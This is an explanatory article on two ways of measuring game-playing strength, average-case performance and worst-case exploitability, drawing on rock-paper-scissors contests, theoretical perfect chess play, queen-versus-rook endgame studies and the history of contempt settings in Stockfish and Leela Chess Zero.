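# Average-case strength and worst-case exploitability: two measures of competence in game-playing and ideal agents

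## Two ways to measure how well a system plays

Researchers measure how well a game-playing program plays in two main ways. Average-case strength is its expected score against a stated population of opponents, such as the entrants in a tournament or the leading professionals. Exploitability assumes an opponent who knows the program's strategy and chooses the most damaging reply. It is how far the program's score against that opponent would fall below the best result the program could have guaranteed. Exploitability belongs to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Average-case strength is closer to what a league table records, and the two measures often rank the same players differently.

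Rock-paper-scissors is a small, well-documented example. In 1999 and 2000, Darse Billings of the University of Alberta ran two contests for programs that play the game in matches of 1,000 rounds. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, played 43 of these programs against one another, scoring 1 for a won round and −1 for a lost round. RussRocker4 gained an average of 172 points per match, the eighth-best result, but lost about 530 points per match to one of the other programs. RandBot, which picks each move at random with equal probability, averaged 0.2 points and came 27th. It lost at most 1.2 points to any other program, the smallest maximum loss in the collection. RussRocker4 is therefore the better choice against this field, but RandBot is better if the opponent is expected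 to have studied the program beforehand.

### Strategies, guarantees and von Neumann's theorem

A strategy gives the probability of each available move in every situation a player can face. A game is zero-sum when the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Chess results (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss) add up to 1 instead, but this makes no practical difference, because subtracting a constant from the payoffs makes the game zero-sum without changing how strategies compare (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*).

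Let u(s, t) be the expected score of a player using strategy s against an opponent using strategy t. This is the payoff averaged over everything random in the game, including the deal of the cards and the players' own random choices. In chess, it is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. The average-case strength of s is the average of u(s, t) over a population of opponents t, weighted by how often the player meets each one.

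The worst case takes a little more building. A best response to s is the strategy that scores highest against s while s stays fixed. In a zero-sum game this is also the strategy that makes u(s, t) as small as possible, since the opponent can gain only what the player loses. A player who assumes that the opponent will find a best response, whatever the player does, should choose the strategy whose worst result is least bad. The score this secures is the minimax value of the game:

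v = max over s of [ min over t of u(s, t) ]

The exploitability of a strategy is its shortfall from that value:

exploitability of s = v − [ min over t of u(s, t) ]

It is zero exactly when s guarantees at least v, and it is never negative because v is by definition the largest of these minima.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. For two players in a zero-sum game, the pair s₀ and t₀ is an equilibrium if, for every other s and t,

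u(s, t₀) ≤ u(s₀, t₀) ≤ u(s₀, t)

On the left, the first player cannot do better than s₀ against t₀. On the right, the second player cannot hold the first player to a lower score than t₀ does.

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the theorem that ties these ideas together, the minimax theorem. It applies to every finite two-player zero-sum game:

max over s of [ min over t of u(s, t) ] = min over t of [ max over s of u(s, t) ]

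The left side is what the first player can get if they must reveal their strategy before the opponent chooses. The right side is what they can get if the opponent must reveal first. Revealing first is never an advantage here, so the left side is never larger than the right. Von Neumann proved that revealing first is no disadvantage either, provided players may randomise. In rock-paper-scissors without randomising, whoever reveals their move first loses, so the left side is −1 and the right side is +1. If players may randomise and have to reveal only their probabilities, a player can announce one third for each move. The opponent can't exploit this, so both sides are 0.

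In these games, therefore, the equilibrium strategies are the same as the strategies with zero exploitability. Schmid gives a short argument that every equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. Suppose s₀ and t₀ form an equilibrium. Since t₀ is a best response to s₀, u(s₀, t₀) is the lowest score s₀ can get. A strategy with a better worst case would score more than this against t₀, so the first player would gain by switching to it, which an equilibrium rules out. The converse uses von Neumann's theorem. It also follows that any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, so a player does not need to know which equilibrium the opponent has in mind.

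An equilibrium strategy guarantees a score of at least v against every opponent. If the players take each side of the game equally often (white and black in chess, for example), the values of the two sides cancel, and a player who follows an equilibrium on both sides cannot lose on average. *Student of Games* (2021) describes this as "perfect defence", and von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern also regarded such strategies as defensive. An equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit mistakes, so an opponent may make serious ones against it without scoring any worse.

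The guarantee also holds only for two-player zero-sum games. Every finite game with more players still has a Nash equilibrium, but Schmid shows that equilibrium strategies may no longer give the best worst-case result, and different equilibria can have different values. If each player follows a different equilibrium, they may all do badly. With no single equilibrium value, there is no fixed baseline for measuring exploitability, which matters for seven-player games like Diplomacy.

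### Rock-paper-scissors by both measures

In one round of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The rules are the same for both players, so the game's minimax value is 0. Suppose the typical opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The table gives the expected score of five strategies against each move and against this typical opponent.

| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against the typical opponent | Exploitability |
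|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 | 1 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 |
| The typical opponent's own | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Always-paper wins against the half of the moves that are rock and loses against the quarter that are scissors, so it scores 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25. No strategy does better against this opponent, so always-paper is a best response. It is also as exploitable as a strategy can be, since an opponent who knows about it can play scissors and win every round. Uniform random play averages zero against every opponent, so it cannot be exploited, but it also gains nothing against an opponent who always plays rock.

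No other strategy in this game has an exploitability of zero. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the opponent earns an average of s − p by playing rock, r − s by playing paper and p − r by playing scissors. These three numbers add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when r, p and s are equal. Any departure from equal thirds therefore exposes the player to some loss, even if the departure is small and profitable against the typical opponent. A player can choose how much exposure to accept in return for a larger profit against typical opponents.

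Before the first contest, Billings (1999) refused to accept a uniform random entry. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, the newsgroup thread where he answered entrants' questions, he wrote that such an entry was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack" because it could not exploit the weaker programs, which he had already announced would be included. He distinguished "optimal" play, which avoids losing, from "maximal" play, which takes risks to exploit the opponent's weaknesses. RandBot finished 27th out of 43, which supports his prediction, as do results from a later online contest with the same match length. According to RPSContest's *Frequently Asked Questions*, random entries win about half of their matches and tend to rank near the middle, while the top entries win 80 to 90%.

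### What average-case strength depends on

A figure for average-case strength means little without knowing which opponents it was averaged over. Always-paper gains a quarter of a point per round against the rock-lover in the table, but Lanctot and colleagues found that it lost an average of 613.5 points per 1,000 rounds against the 43 contest programs. Most of those programs use a record of the opponent's past moves to predict the next one, and a strategy that always plays paper is easy to predict.

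Programs that learn show the same dependence. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network against the whole collection, and it averaged about 220 points per match. When they trained it on 33 of the programs and tested it on the other ten, the average dropped to between 120 and 130. Much of what the network learned carried over, so the contest programs evidently share some patterns of play. But close to half of its measured strength came from familiarity with particular opponents.

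Organisers of a contest also choose a population of opponents. Billings planned to score his contest in two formats, each averaging a program's results over a different set of opponents. One was a round robin in which the margin of every match counted, which favours programs that win the most from weak opponents. In the other, the lowest finishers dropped out in stages until only the strongest programs were playing one another, and a program could win that stage by beating every rival narrowly.

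Head-to-head results can also form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Any ranking of such players depends on who else is in the pool and how often they play each other.

The best-known summary of such results is the Elo rating, a number fitted to a player's game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score when they meet. It is an average-case measure because the results come from opponents the player has actually faced, not from the opponent that would do best against it.

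### What exploitability depends on

Exploitability is measured against a single hypothetical opponent rather than a population. This opponent knows the player's full strategy and has unlimited computation to find the best reply. The measure depends heavily on both assumptions.

An opponent with full knowledge of a strategy knows its probabilities but not the outcome of each random choice. This distinction mattered in Billings's contest, where the programmer Tim Dierks submitted an entry called Nostradamus. It worked out the internal state of the computer's random-number generator, which let it predict each "random" move, and it won every round against the uniform random program. Billings congratulated Dierks and kept the entry out of the official event. Uniform random play has zero exploitability in theory, but the program implementing it was as exploitable as always-paper to anyone who could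 predict the generator.

Worst-case performance is harder to measure for programs that calculate their moves during play or remember earlier games. Schmid shows that such a program can follow an equilibrium at every move and still be highly exploitable, because moves taken from different equilibria may not form a single equilibrium when combined. The worst case for these programs has to cover a whole series of games against an opponent who can influence what the program remembers.

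Finding an exact best response requires working through the entire tree of possible positions, which is easy in rock-paper-scissors but infeasible in most games that people care about. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, put the feasible limit at about the size of two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and roughly 10^14 decision points. The no-limit form has around 10^160, and Go about 10^170.

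One obstacle does fall away. Exploitability is a shortfall from the minimax value, and in a large game nobody knows the minimax value. The usual remedy is to average over the two sides of the game. If a program uses strategy s₁ when it moves first and s₂ when it moves second, its exploitability is

½ × [ (the most anyone can win moving second against s₁) + (the most anyone can win moving first against s₂) ]

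The minimax values of the two sides are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the sum, leaving only the best response to find.

Here researchers settle for an approximate best response. They hold the program's strategy fixed, which turns the game into a one-player problem, and then use search or machine learning to find an opponent that wins as much as possible. That opponent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, because the true best response wins at least as much. A matching upper bound would require a proof that no opponent does better, and failing to find a better one doesn't prove that none exists.

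The worst losses in the rock-paper-scissors collection average 316 points per match, but these are lower bounds on exploitability because they consider only the other programs as possible exploiters. When Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning programs against each of the 43 and kept the best result, the average rose to 420. Greenberg, which won the second contest according to ICGA's *Roshambo*, had the highest average score, 288 points, and lost no more than 3.6 points per match to any program in the collection. That makes it excellent by both measures within this field, but an opponent written specifically to exploit it could beat it by more.

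Timbers and colleagues tested how much such methods miss by running them against very simple poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. The game was no-limit hold'em with a restricted menu of bets. They measured exploitability in big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets), summing losses over both seats. A strategy that always calls has an exploitability of 2.33. Their trained opponent found only 1.61, while an older method that relies on a poker-specific rule of thumb found 2.31. A strategy that acts at random has an exploitability of 8.80, of which the trained opponent found 8.71 and the older method only 5.69. Neither method was reliably better, and in a full-sized game no exact figure is available to check them against.

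More recent work has the same limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, computed exact exploitability for four small games, the largest of which has about 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. For larger games, including no-limit hold'em and Battleship, they trained an opponent for a fixed number of steps and reported its winnings as a lower bound on exploitability. Because they could not be sure how tight the bound was, they supplemented it with an average-case measure, head-to-head matches between the programs.

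### Equal exploitability, unequal strength

Exploitability, even when it is known exactly, doesn't measure how well a system plays against typical opponents. Schmid gives the example of a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play. It is as exploitable as a program that resigns every game, since a best response beats both every time, but it is clearly better at chess. Similarly, the three single-move strategies in rock-paper-scissors each have an exploitability of 1, but they score +0.25, 0 and −0.25 against the typical opponent.

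*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) reports results from a small version of the board game Hex in which the players cannot see each other's stones. A program trained for ten million steps with PPO, a standard learning method, had an approximate exploitability of 1.00, the maximum. So did a bot that always made the first legal move on its list. Yet in direct matches, PPO programs tended to beat that bot, and by a wider margin than any other method in the comparison. In a hidden-information version of tic-tac-toe, PPO had slightly lower exploitability than the bot, about 0.9 against 1.00, but tended to lose to it.

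Schmid's two chess programs differ in how hard it is to find the winning reply. By design, exploitability does not measure this difficulty, because it is defined against an opponent with unlimited computation that finds every flaw. Timbers and colleagues suggest also recording how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win, which is none against the program that always resigns.

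## A perfect chess player and the draws it would accept

A chess player with zero exploitability could not lose a long match in which it played White and Black equally often. Its Elo rating, however, would depend on how it chose between moves that are equally good in theory, and on whom it played.

If both sides play perfectly, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. This theoretical result is the position's minimax value. Nobody has proved what it is for the starting position, though most experts expect a draw. A game starts with 32 pieces. Tables of perfect play cover every position with up to seven and, according to *What if chess would be solved?*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, some with eight. If chess is a draw, a perfect player will usually have several moves that keep the draw, and minimax doesn't rank them because they all have the same value.

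### Definitions of perfect play

The simplest perfect player picks at random among the moves that don't worsen the theoretical result. It would probably open with a pointless pawn move at the edge of the board as often as with a good move in the centre. It would give up small advantages and drift into positions that a grandmaster would call bad. As its position got worse, fewer moves would hold the draw, but it would always play one of them. It would never lose from a drawn position, but a strong opponent would have little trouble drawing with it.

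A tie-breaking rule can make this player stronger without making it exploitable. One common rule is to win as quickly as possible and lose as slowly as possible, but it doesn't help in a drawn position and can be bad advice in a lost one. *What if chess would be solved?* gives an example in which the move that loses most slowly gives away the queen and leaves a hopeless endgame. The author would instead play a move that allows checkmate in four moves, because the game is likely to end in a draw if the opponent doesn't see the whole sequence.

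Another rule is to let a strong engine, such as Stockfish, choose among the theoretically best moves. The player would probably play far better this way, but the choice of engine and thinking time is arbitrary. Ties can also be broken without an engine, by assuming that each of the opponent's moves has a tiny chance, such as 1 in 100,000, of being replaced by a random legal move. Two moves that both draw in ordinary chess will then usually have slightly different expected scores, and the player chooses the one with the higher score. This favours positions in which a random move by the opponent would lose, although real opponents don't make mistakes at random.

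All of these players have zero exploitability. Under a different definition, which doesn't guarantee this, a perfect player chooses whichever move has the highest expected score given how the actual opponent behaves. This strategy is called a best response, and it includes moves that lose in theory if the opponent will fail to refute them. It differs for each opponent, and the one that does best against Stockfish might lose to a player that never makes a theoretical mistake. Some existing programs take a small step in this direction, such as engines with a "contempt" setting and LeelaQueenOdds, a bot that plays humans without its queen.

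### Why the rating has no single value

If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the Elo formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of about 0.76, and a player rated equal to its opponent has an expected score of 0.5. A player who draws every game therefore ends up with the average rating of its opponents.

One guess is that the player who picks randomly among drawing moves would draw 97 to 99% of its games against grandmasters. If it won the rest, it would average between 0.505 and 0.515 points per game, which the formula converts to a rating only 3 to 10 points above theirs. The best human players are further ahead of the average grandmaster than that. Against top engines it would also draw nearly every game, so its rating would be close to theirs. The same player could therefore be rated as an ordinary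 grandmaster if it played only grandmasters, and as one of the strongest players in the world if it played only top engines.

An author of a leading chess engine guesses that the player that maximises expected score would be rated thousands of points higher than this against Stockfish. The guess is untestable because nobody can build either player.

Extrapolated ratings for perfect play vary widely. Draw rates rise with playing strength, and a straight line through the data reaches 100% at a rating of about 5,200. In one set of experiments, an engine gained about 66 points for each extra half-move it looked ahead. Extending this trend from 20 half-moves to 80 gives a rating of about 6,900. Extending it to 128, the average length of a game between computers in one large collection, gives about 10,000.

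We can also estimate an upper limit on a perfect player's Elo lead. Suppose its opponent chooses at random among three sensible moves each turn, and at least one of them keeps the draw. Over 40 moves, the opponent has at least a (1/3)^40 chance of playing perfectly, so its expected score is at least half of that. Under the Elo formula, this limits the perfect player's lead to a little under 8,000 points. If the game lasts 64 moves, the limit rises to more than 12,000.

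These figures are guesses. They come from applying the formula far beyond any observed results and assuming that there is only one way to play perfectly. Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, predicts a much lower limit, with no player or program ever getting much beyond 4,000. *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, the ChessBase article that gives his prediction, explains it by the fact that Elo is a relative scale.

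### A position with three moves

A toy example shows how the definitions come apart. Suppose a position is a theoretical draw and the player has three moves:

- After move A, every reply draws, so the expected score is 0.5.
- After move B, only one reply draws and all others lose. The opponent finds it 70% of the time, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65.
- Move C loses to one reply, which the opponent finds 20% of the time, and wins otherwise. The expected score is 0.8.

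Minimax ranks A and B equal, because the worst result of each is a draw, and puts C last, because its worst result is a loss. Expected score puts C first, then B, then A. The order changes as the opponent improves:

| Opponent finds the draw after B | Opponent finds the refutation of C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | C |
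| 80% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | B |
| 90% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 | B |
| 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | A or B |

Against a perfect opponent, expected score ranks the moves the same way minimax does. Against an imperfect opponent, C has a higher expected score than B only if the opponent finds the refutation of C less than half as often as they would find the draw after B.

B scores at least as well as A against every opponent, so a player can prefer it without knowing much about the opponent. C is riskier because the case for it depends on the player's model of the opponent being right. A player who expects the opponent to find the refutation 20% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, will average 0.3 instead of the expected 0.8.

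Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, worked out a condition for when a gamble like C pays. In his model, the opponent makes a mistake with probability p, and the player's prediction of whether they will do so is wrong with probability e, which is below ½. Acting on these predictions beats always making the theoretically best move only if

(size of the opponent's mistakes) / (cost of the player's own inferior move) > q(1 − q) / [ (1 − 2e) × p(1 − p) ]

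where q = p + e − 2pe is how often the player predicts a mistake. If the predictions are perfect, the right side is 1, so the opponent's mistakes need only be larger than the player's sacrifice. If the opponent errs half the time and a quarter of the predictions are wrong, the mistakes have to be twice as large, and if 40% are wrong, five times. With imperfect predictions, the requirement also becomes impossible to meet as the opponent approaches perfection, or approaches making a mistake on every move. When the inferior move costs nothing, as with B in place of A, any prediction better than chance is an improvement.

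### Checkers and drawn endgames

Checkers is the best-known game for which a perfect player exists. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw with perfect play, and their proof supplies a strategy that never loses from the starting position. The proof does not show which drawing moves are hardest for an opponent to answer.

Strong checkers programs were already drawing almost all their games by then. In a 624-game match in 2004, Cake++ beat KingsRow by three wins to one, with 620 draws. The Elo formula converts that result to a rating difference of about one point. Results between two near-perfect players give very little evidence of how either would do against a weaker one.

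King, rook and bishop against king and rook is usually a theoretical draw, but it is difficult to defend, and the English grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly won it 27 times out of 27. The player who picks randomly among drawing moves would waste these winning chances. In a similar position in *What if chess would be solved?*, giving up the bishop still draws, so that player would be as likely to give it up as to play a move that keeps up the pressure.

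### Queen against rook

The most detailed evidence about perfect play against fallible opponents comes from the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. In theory, the side with the queen nearly always wins, by capturing the rook or giving checkmate within 31 moves. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, the computer scientist who built the chess machine Belle, computed a table of perfect play (an endgame tablebase) for these positions. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* reports that leading players at a tournament in New Jersey called the win easy, then repeatedly failed to achieve it against the computer's defence.

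One of them was Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion. Browne played the side with the queen against Belle in one of the hardest winning positions. He had 50 moves to win, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. In the first game, by Jansen's count, 12 of Browne's 45 moves were mistakes that together added 23 moves to the length of the win, and the game was a draw. After about a week of preparation Browne tried again. This time his mistakes added only 19 moves, and he won on the 50th move.

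Players had thought the endgame easy because they had seen it played only between humans. Jansen found 24 games between masters that reached it, and the side with the queen won all of them. The winners lost an average of 0.72 moves to mistakes for each move they made, but the defenders lost 0.83, so the errors roughly cancelled out. Jansen estimated that against a perfect defender, the average master could win within 50 moves only from positions at most 14 moves from a win. Masters would therefore have failed against a tablebase in many of the positions they won against each other.

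Jansen then tested whether a program in a lost position could defend better by taking its opponent's habits into account than by following the tablebase and losing as slowly as possible. The program used both the tablebase and a rough model of human play, which assumed, for example, that people like to give check and attack the rook. It looked four half-moves ahead and chose the move predicted to leave the opponent furthest from winning, even if that move shortened the loss by up to four moves against perfect play. This risks very little in theory, because the defender is already losing and a faster loss doesn't change the theoretical result unless the 50-move limit is close.

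Four people and one chess program played against both kinds of defender. Their mistakes set them back an average of 1.36 moves per turn against the program with the human model, and 0.99 against the defender that always lost as slowly as possible. The program with the human model therefore created harder problems, but it sacrificed moves to do so. After subtracting those sacrifices, its opponents' net loss was 0.94 moves per turn, slightly less than against the other defender. A revised version limited to sacrifices of three moves gave much the same result.

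Jansen's formula suggests a reason. Masters make a mistake on about a third of their moves in this endgame, losing an average of 2.24 moves each time, and Jansen put the program's prediction error at roughly 15 to 40%. With these figures, the opponent's mistakes have to be between 1.5 and 5.6 times as large as the sacrifice for it to be worthwhile. Giving up one move can help if the predictions are good, but giving up three or four cannot. A third version, limited to one-move sacrifices, did better against two opponents than choosing at random among the moves that delay the loss longest, and about equally well against another. There were too few games to settle the matter.

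The safer option is to use an opponent model only to break ties. Haworth, in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, applied this idea to Browne's games. He described a fallible attacker by a single number, c, for competence. The attacker chooses a position that is d moves from a win with probability proportional to d^(−c). If c is 0, all moves are equally likely. If c is 20, a move that leaves a 10-move win is nearly seven times as likely as one that leaves an 11-move win. The defender can start without assuming a value for c and update the estimate after each of the attacker's moves.

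On this model Browne played roughly like an attacker with a c of 20. In the second game Belle had four important choices between equally slow losses and apparently made them at random, picking the best option only once. Haworth calculated that better choices would have been worth about 0.3 of a move. Browne won with no moves to spare, so even that small gain might have been enough for a second draw. Deliberately giving up moves would probably never have helped.

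No fixed tie-breaking rule would have found the best move against every attacker. In one position from the second game, Haworth found three rook moves that were all perfect by the tablebase's standard, but one was best against an attacker with a competence c below 19.7, another up to 36, and the third above that. Haworth and Andrist's *Model Endgame Analysis* later ran the model in a chess engine and found that the results closely matched theoretical predictions, though this tests the model's mathematics and not whether people make mistakes in the way it assumes.

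One of Jansen's positions shows why that assumption matters. His program let the attacker's win come one move closer in order to leave only one best reply, where the tablebase's choice would have left five. Its opponent, an International Master, missed that reply and lost four moves. Haworth analysed the same sacrifice and concluded that it helps only against attackers with a c below 2.5, far weaker than Browne. Haworth's model uses only how far each move leaves the attacker from a win, while Jansen's also includes the habits the sacrifice was meant to exploit.

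## Contempt settings in chess engines

Contempt is a setting that makes a chess engine treat its opponent as weaker, or stronger, than itself. With positive contempt, an engine will sometimes choose a slightly worse position over a draw, because a draw is a bad result for the stronger player and a weaker opponent may make a mistake if the game continues. This deliberately departs from minimax, which picks the same move against every opponent and so ranked the gamble last in the toy position with three moves.

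### Scoring a draw below zero

Costalba (2012) added contempt as an experiment to Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, and called it "very crude and very basic" in a note accompanying the change. Next Chess Move, a website that tests successive versions of Stockfish, lists the note under the version's date and time, as *Dev Builds » 20121005-0628*.

Stockfish measures positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and scores an equal position as zero. It normally also scores a draw by repetition or by the fifty-move rule as zero. Costalba's patch scored these draws as −c instead, where c is the contempt value.

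Suppose contempt is 20, and Stockfish can either repeat moves for a draw or play on in a position that it scores at −10. It would normally take the draw, which scores 0, but contempt lowers the draw's score to −20, so it plays on. If the alternative scored −30, it would still take the draw. The contempt value is therefore the most that the engine will give up, by its own estimate, to avoid a draw. A negative value makes the engine accept draws even when it is slightly ahead, which is useful against a stronger opponent.

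The patch left the default contempt at zero. Eight days later, Costalba (2012), in *Dev Builds » 20121013-0840*, made contempt's effect fade to zero in the endgame, where it seemed to do harm.

### Tests against weaker and equal opponents

A contempt setting should gain points against weaker opponents without losing many against equal ones. lucasart (2014), in *Dev Builds » 20140714-2314*, tested a value of 20 in 40,000 games against the existing version of Stockfish and 40,000 against the much older Stockfish 3. The setting made no measurable difference against the equal opponent and gained about 6 Elo points against the weaker one.

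Against Stockfish 3, the version with the change drew 1,196 fewer games than the version without it, won 878 more and lost 318 more. Avoiding draws therefore led to some extra losses, but nearly three times as many extra wins. The net gain was 280 points from 40,000 games. lucasart thought the true gain was larger, because the testing system cut many games short and declared them drawn.

A new version of contempt in December 2017 added a bonus to the score of Stockfish's side. Stockfish then calculated two scores for every position, one suited to the middlegame and one to the endgame, and averaged them according to how many pieces were left. The bonus was twice as large in the middlegame score. In *Stockfish no longer has contempt*, a thread that Madeleine Birchfield started in 2021, a forum member called syzygy explained that the stronger player has more chances to outplay the weaker one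 when more pieces remain, while extra strength doesn't help in a dead drawn endgame. Because the bonus shrank as pieces came off the board, the engine avoided exchanges. It also avoided immediate draws, since a repetition scored exactly zero and an equal position full of pieces scored above zero.

Nicolet (2017), in *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625*, tested this version with a contempt of 40 against Stockfish 7. The contempt setting raised the tested version's lead by about 33 Elo points, or roughly four more points per hundred games by the Elo formula.

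Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*, reports that the gain against Stockfish 7 kept growing as contempt rose to 40. Against the current version, however, values of 10, 15 and 20 passed a test for lost strength and 25 failed. The developers set the default to 20, the highest value that passed, as a compromise between "risk and safety". A higher setting would probably have won more points from weak engines but lost some against an equal one.

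In November 2018, Vizvezdenec applied the same rule and raised the default contempt from 21 to 24 centipawns (*Dev Builds » 20181119-0847*). One stated aim was "to top the rating lists". The table gives the published results.

| Source | Contempt | Opponent | Elo lead before | Elo lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lucasart | 20 | Existing version | 0 | 0.1 |
| lucasart | 20 | Stockfish 3 | 182.9 | 189.3 |
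| Nicolet | 40 | Stockfish 7 | 121.2 | 154.1 |
| Nicolet | 20 | Same version without contempt, long games | 0 | 2.3 |
| Vizvezdenec | 24 instead of 21 | Stockfish 9 | 51.7 | 52.2 |

The results against equal opponents are within the margin of error, and so is the difference between 21 and 24. The large gain came from a high setting against a clearly weaker engine.

Contempt also made an engine's measured strength depend more on which opponents it played. According to the 2018 release announcement, Stockfish 9 was about 45 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 8 in self-play and would show a larger gain in rating lists that include other engines, because contempt was now on by default.

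### Analysis and the removal of the setting

Many people use Stockfish to evaluate positions, and contempt distorts those evaluations. In *New Stockfish contempt*, Jouni complained that a January 2018 version gave a score of −0.11 after White's ordinary first move 1.e4, meaning that Black was slightly better. It was Black's turn, so Stockfish had treated Black as its own side and added the contempt bonus to Black's score.

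In response, *Dev Builds » 20180418-1549* (syzygy1, 2018) added an option that lets users apply contempt in analysis to White, to Black, to both sides in turn or to neither. The option did not change match play.

Birchfield objected that the default contempt setting still inflated scores by 24 centipawns, and that many people used Stockfish through websites where they couldn't turn it off. Another forum member replied that the setting was meant to win points from weaker opponents, not to give accurate scores, but added that he set contempt to zero for his own serious analysis.

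Stockfish originally scored positions with a handwritten evaluation, a long list of features such as pawn structure and king safety. In 2020 its developers introduced NNUE, a small neural network that learns to score positions and runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Contempt worked only with the handwritten evaluation. Nicolet (2021) removed the setting in June of that year, reporting in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* that the team had tried hard to make contempt work with NNUE "but nothing really worked".

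It isn't clear why contempt stopped working in Stockfish with NNUE. A forum member, syzygy, first argued that Stockfish's method could not work with NNUE, which produces one score instead of separate middlegame and endgame scores. He soon withdrew the argument, because a programmer could add a bonus that shrinks as pieces leave the board. Someone had apparently tested something similar without a clear effect. Other members pointed out that Komodo Dragon, a rival engine with the same kind of network, still had a working contempt setting, so the problem seems to have been specific to Stockfish.

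Nicolet removed the base contempt that users could set but kept, under the name "trend", the part of the bonus that rose when Stockfish was winning and fell when it was losing. Cardanobile (2018) had introduced this part as "dynamic contempt" in February 2018, in *Dev Builds » 20180209-1807*. With a base of 18 centipawns, the total bonus ranged from −2 to 38.

Five months later, Nicolet (2021) added a related feature called optimism in *Dev Builds » 20211121-2018*, which makes Stockfish keep more pieces on the board and take slightly more risks. Unlike contempt, optimism had to gain points against the current version of Stockfish before the developers would accept it. In the longer games it won 30,762, lost 30,287 and drew 60,607, a gain of about 1.4 Elo points. It also leaves the displayed scores unchanged on average, which addresses the complaint about analysis.

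### How Leela recalculates the chances of winning

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine whose neural network learns from games the engine plays against itself. For each position, the network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Stockfish's 2012 patch changed how much a draw was worth, but Leela's contempt setting changes the estimated chances of all three results.

Leela Chess Zero's developers introduced this form of contempt in version 0.30.0 in July 2023. Their document, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, lists the main settings ("WDL" stands for win, draw and loss).

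| Setting | Meaning |
|---|---|
| WDLCalibrationElo | The rating of the side that contempt favours |
| Contempt | That side's rating minus the opponent's |
| ContemptMode | Whether Leela is playing, or analysing for White or for Black |
| WDLDrawRateReference | The draw rate that the network predicts from the starting position, about 58% for strong networks in 2023 |
| WDLDrawRateTarget | The draw rate to simulate, which the user can set directly instead of giving a rating |
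| WDLContemptAttenuation | A multiplier that strengthens or weakens contempt |
| WDLEvalObjectivity | How far the displayed score should leave out the effect of contempt |

The ratings should describe play in fast games. For slower games, the developers suggest adding 50 points for each doubling of thinking time.

Let W be the network's estimated chance of winning and L its chance of losing. Leela first converts these into two other numbers:

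a = ln(1/L − 1) and b = ln(1/W − 1)

s = 2 / (a + b) and μ = (a − b) / (a + b)

μ measures which side is better and by how much, and s measures how uncertain the result is. It is as if each game produced a random number from a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred at μ with its width set by s. A number above 1 is a win, a number below −1 is a loss, and anything in between is a draw. A μ of 1 therefore means a 50% chance of winning, as does a displayed score of +1.00 in Leela's new scoring system.

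Contempt moves μ in favour of the stronger player. Leela then calculates new chances from the new values, μ′ and s′:

W′ = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − μ′)/s′))

L′ = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + μ′)/s′))

The chance of a draw is whatever remains. Suppose the network gives each side a 21% chance of winning and a 58% chance of a draw. Then a and b are both about 1.32, so s is 0.75 and μ is 0. If contempt raises μ by 0.2 and leaves s unchanged, the chance of winning rises to about 26% and the chance of losing falls to about 17%. The expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.544, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 31 points.

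The draw-rate settings change s. In an equal position with draw rate d, s is 1 / ln[(1 + d)/(1 − d)]. A draw rate of 58% gives an s of 0.75, and 30% gives 1.62. Leela widens the curve to simulate weaker players, who draw less often, and narrows it to simulate very accurate players.

This model predates Leela's contempt. In the forum discussion *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2* (Ajedrecista), Oliver Roese traced it to Bayesian Elo, Rémi Coulom's program for estimating ratings. The program models each game using the rating difference between the players and a "draw margin" that the difference has to overcome. In these terms, μ is the rating difference divided by the draw margin, and s shrinks as the margin grows.

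Ajedrecista also gives the size of Leela's contempt in a position as s², so contempt matters much more in sharp positions than in drawish ones. In another equal position, where each side has only a 5% chance of winning, s is 0.34. If the shift in μ is proportional to s², a shift of 0.2 in the sharper position above corresponds to one of 0.04 here, which raises the expected score to only 0.506. Without contempt, Leela would rate the two positions equally, but with it the sharper one is clearly better, at 0.544.

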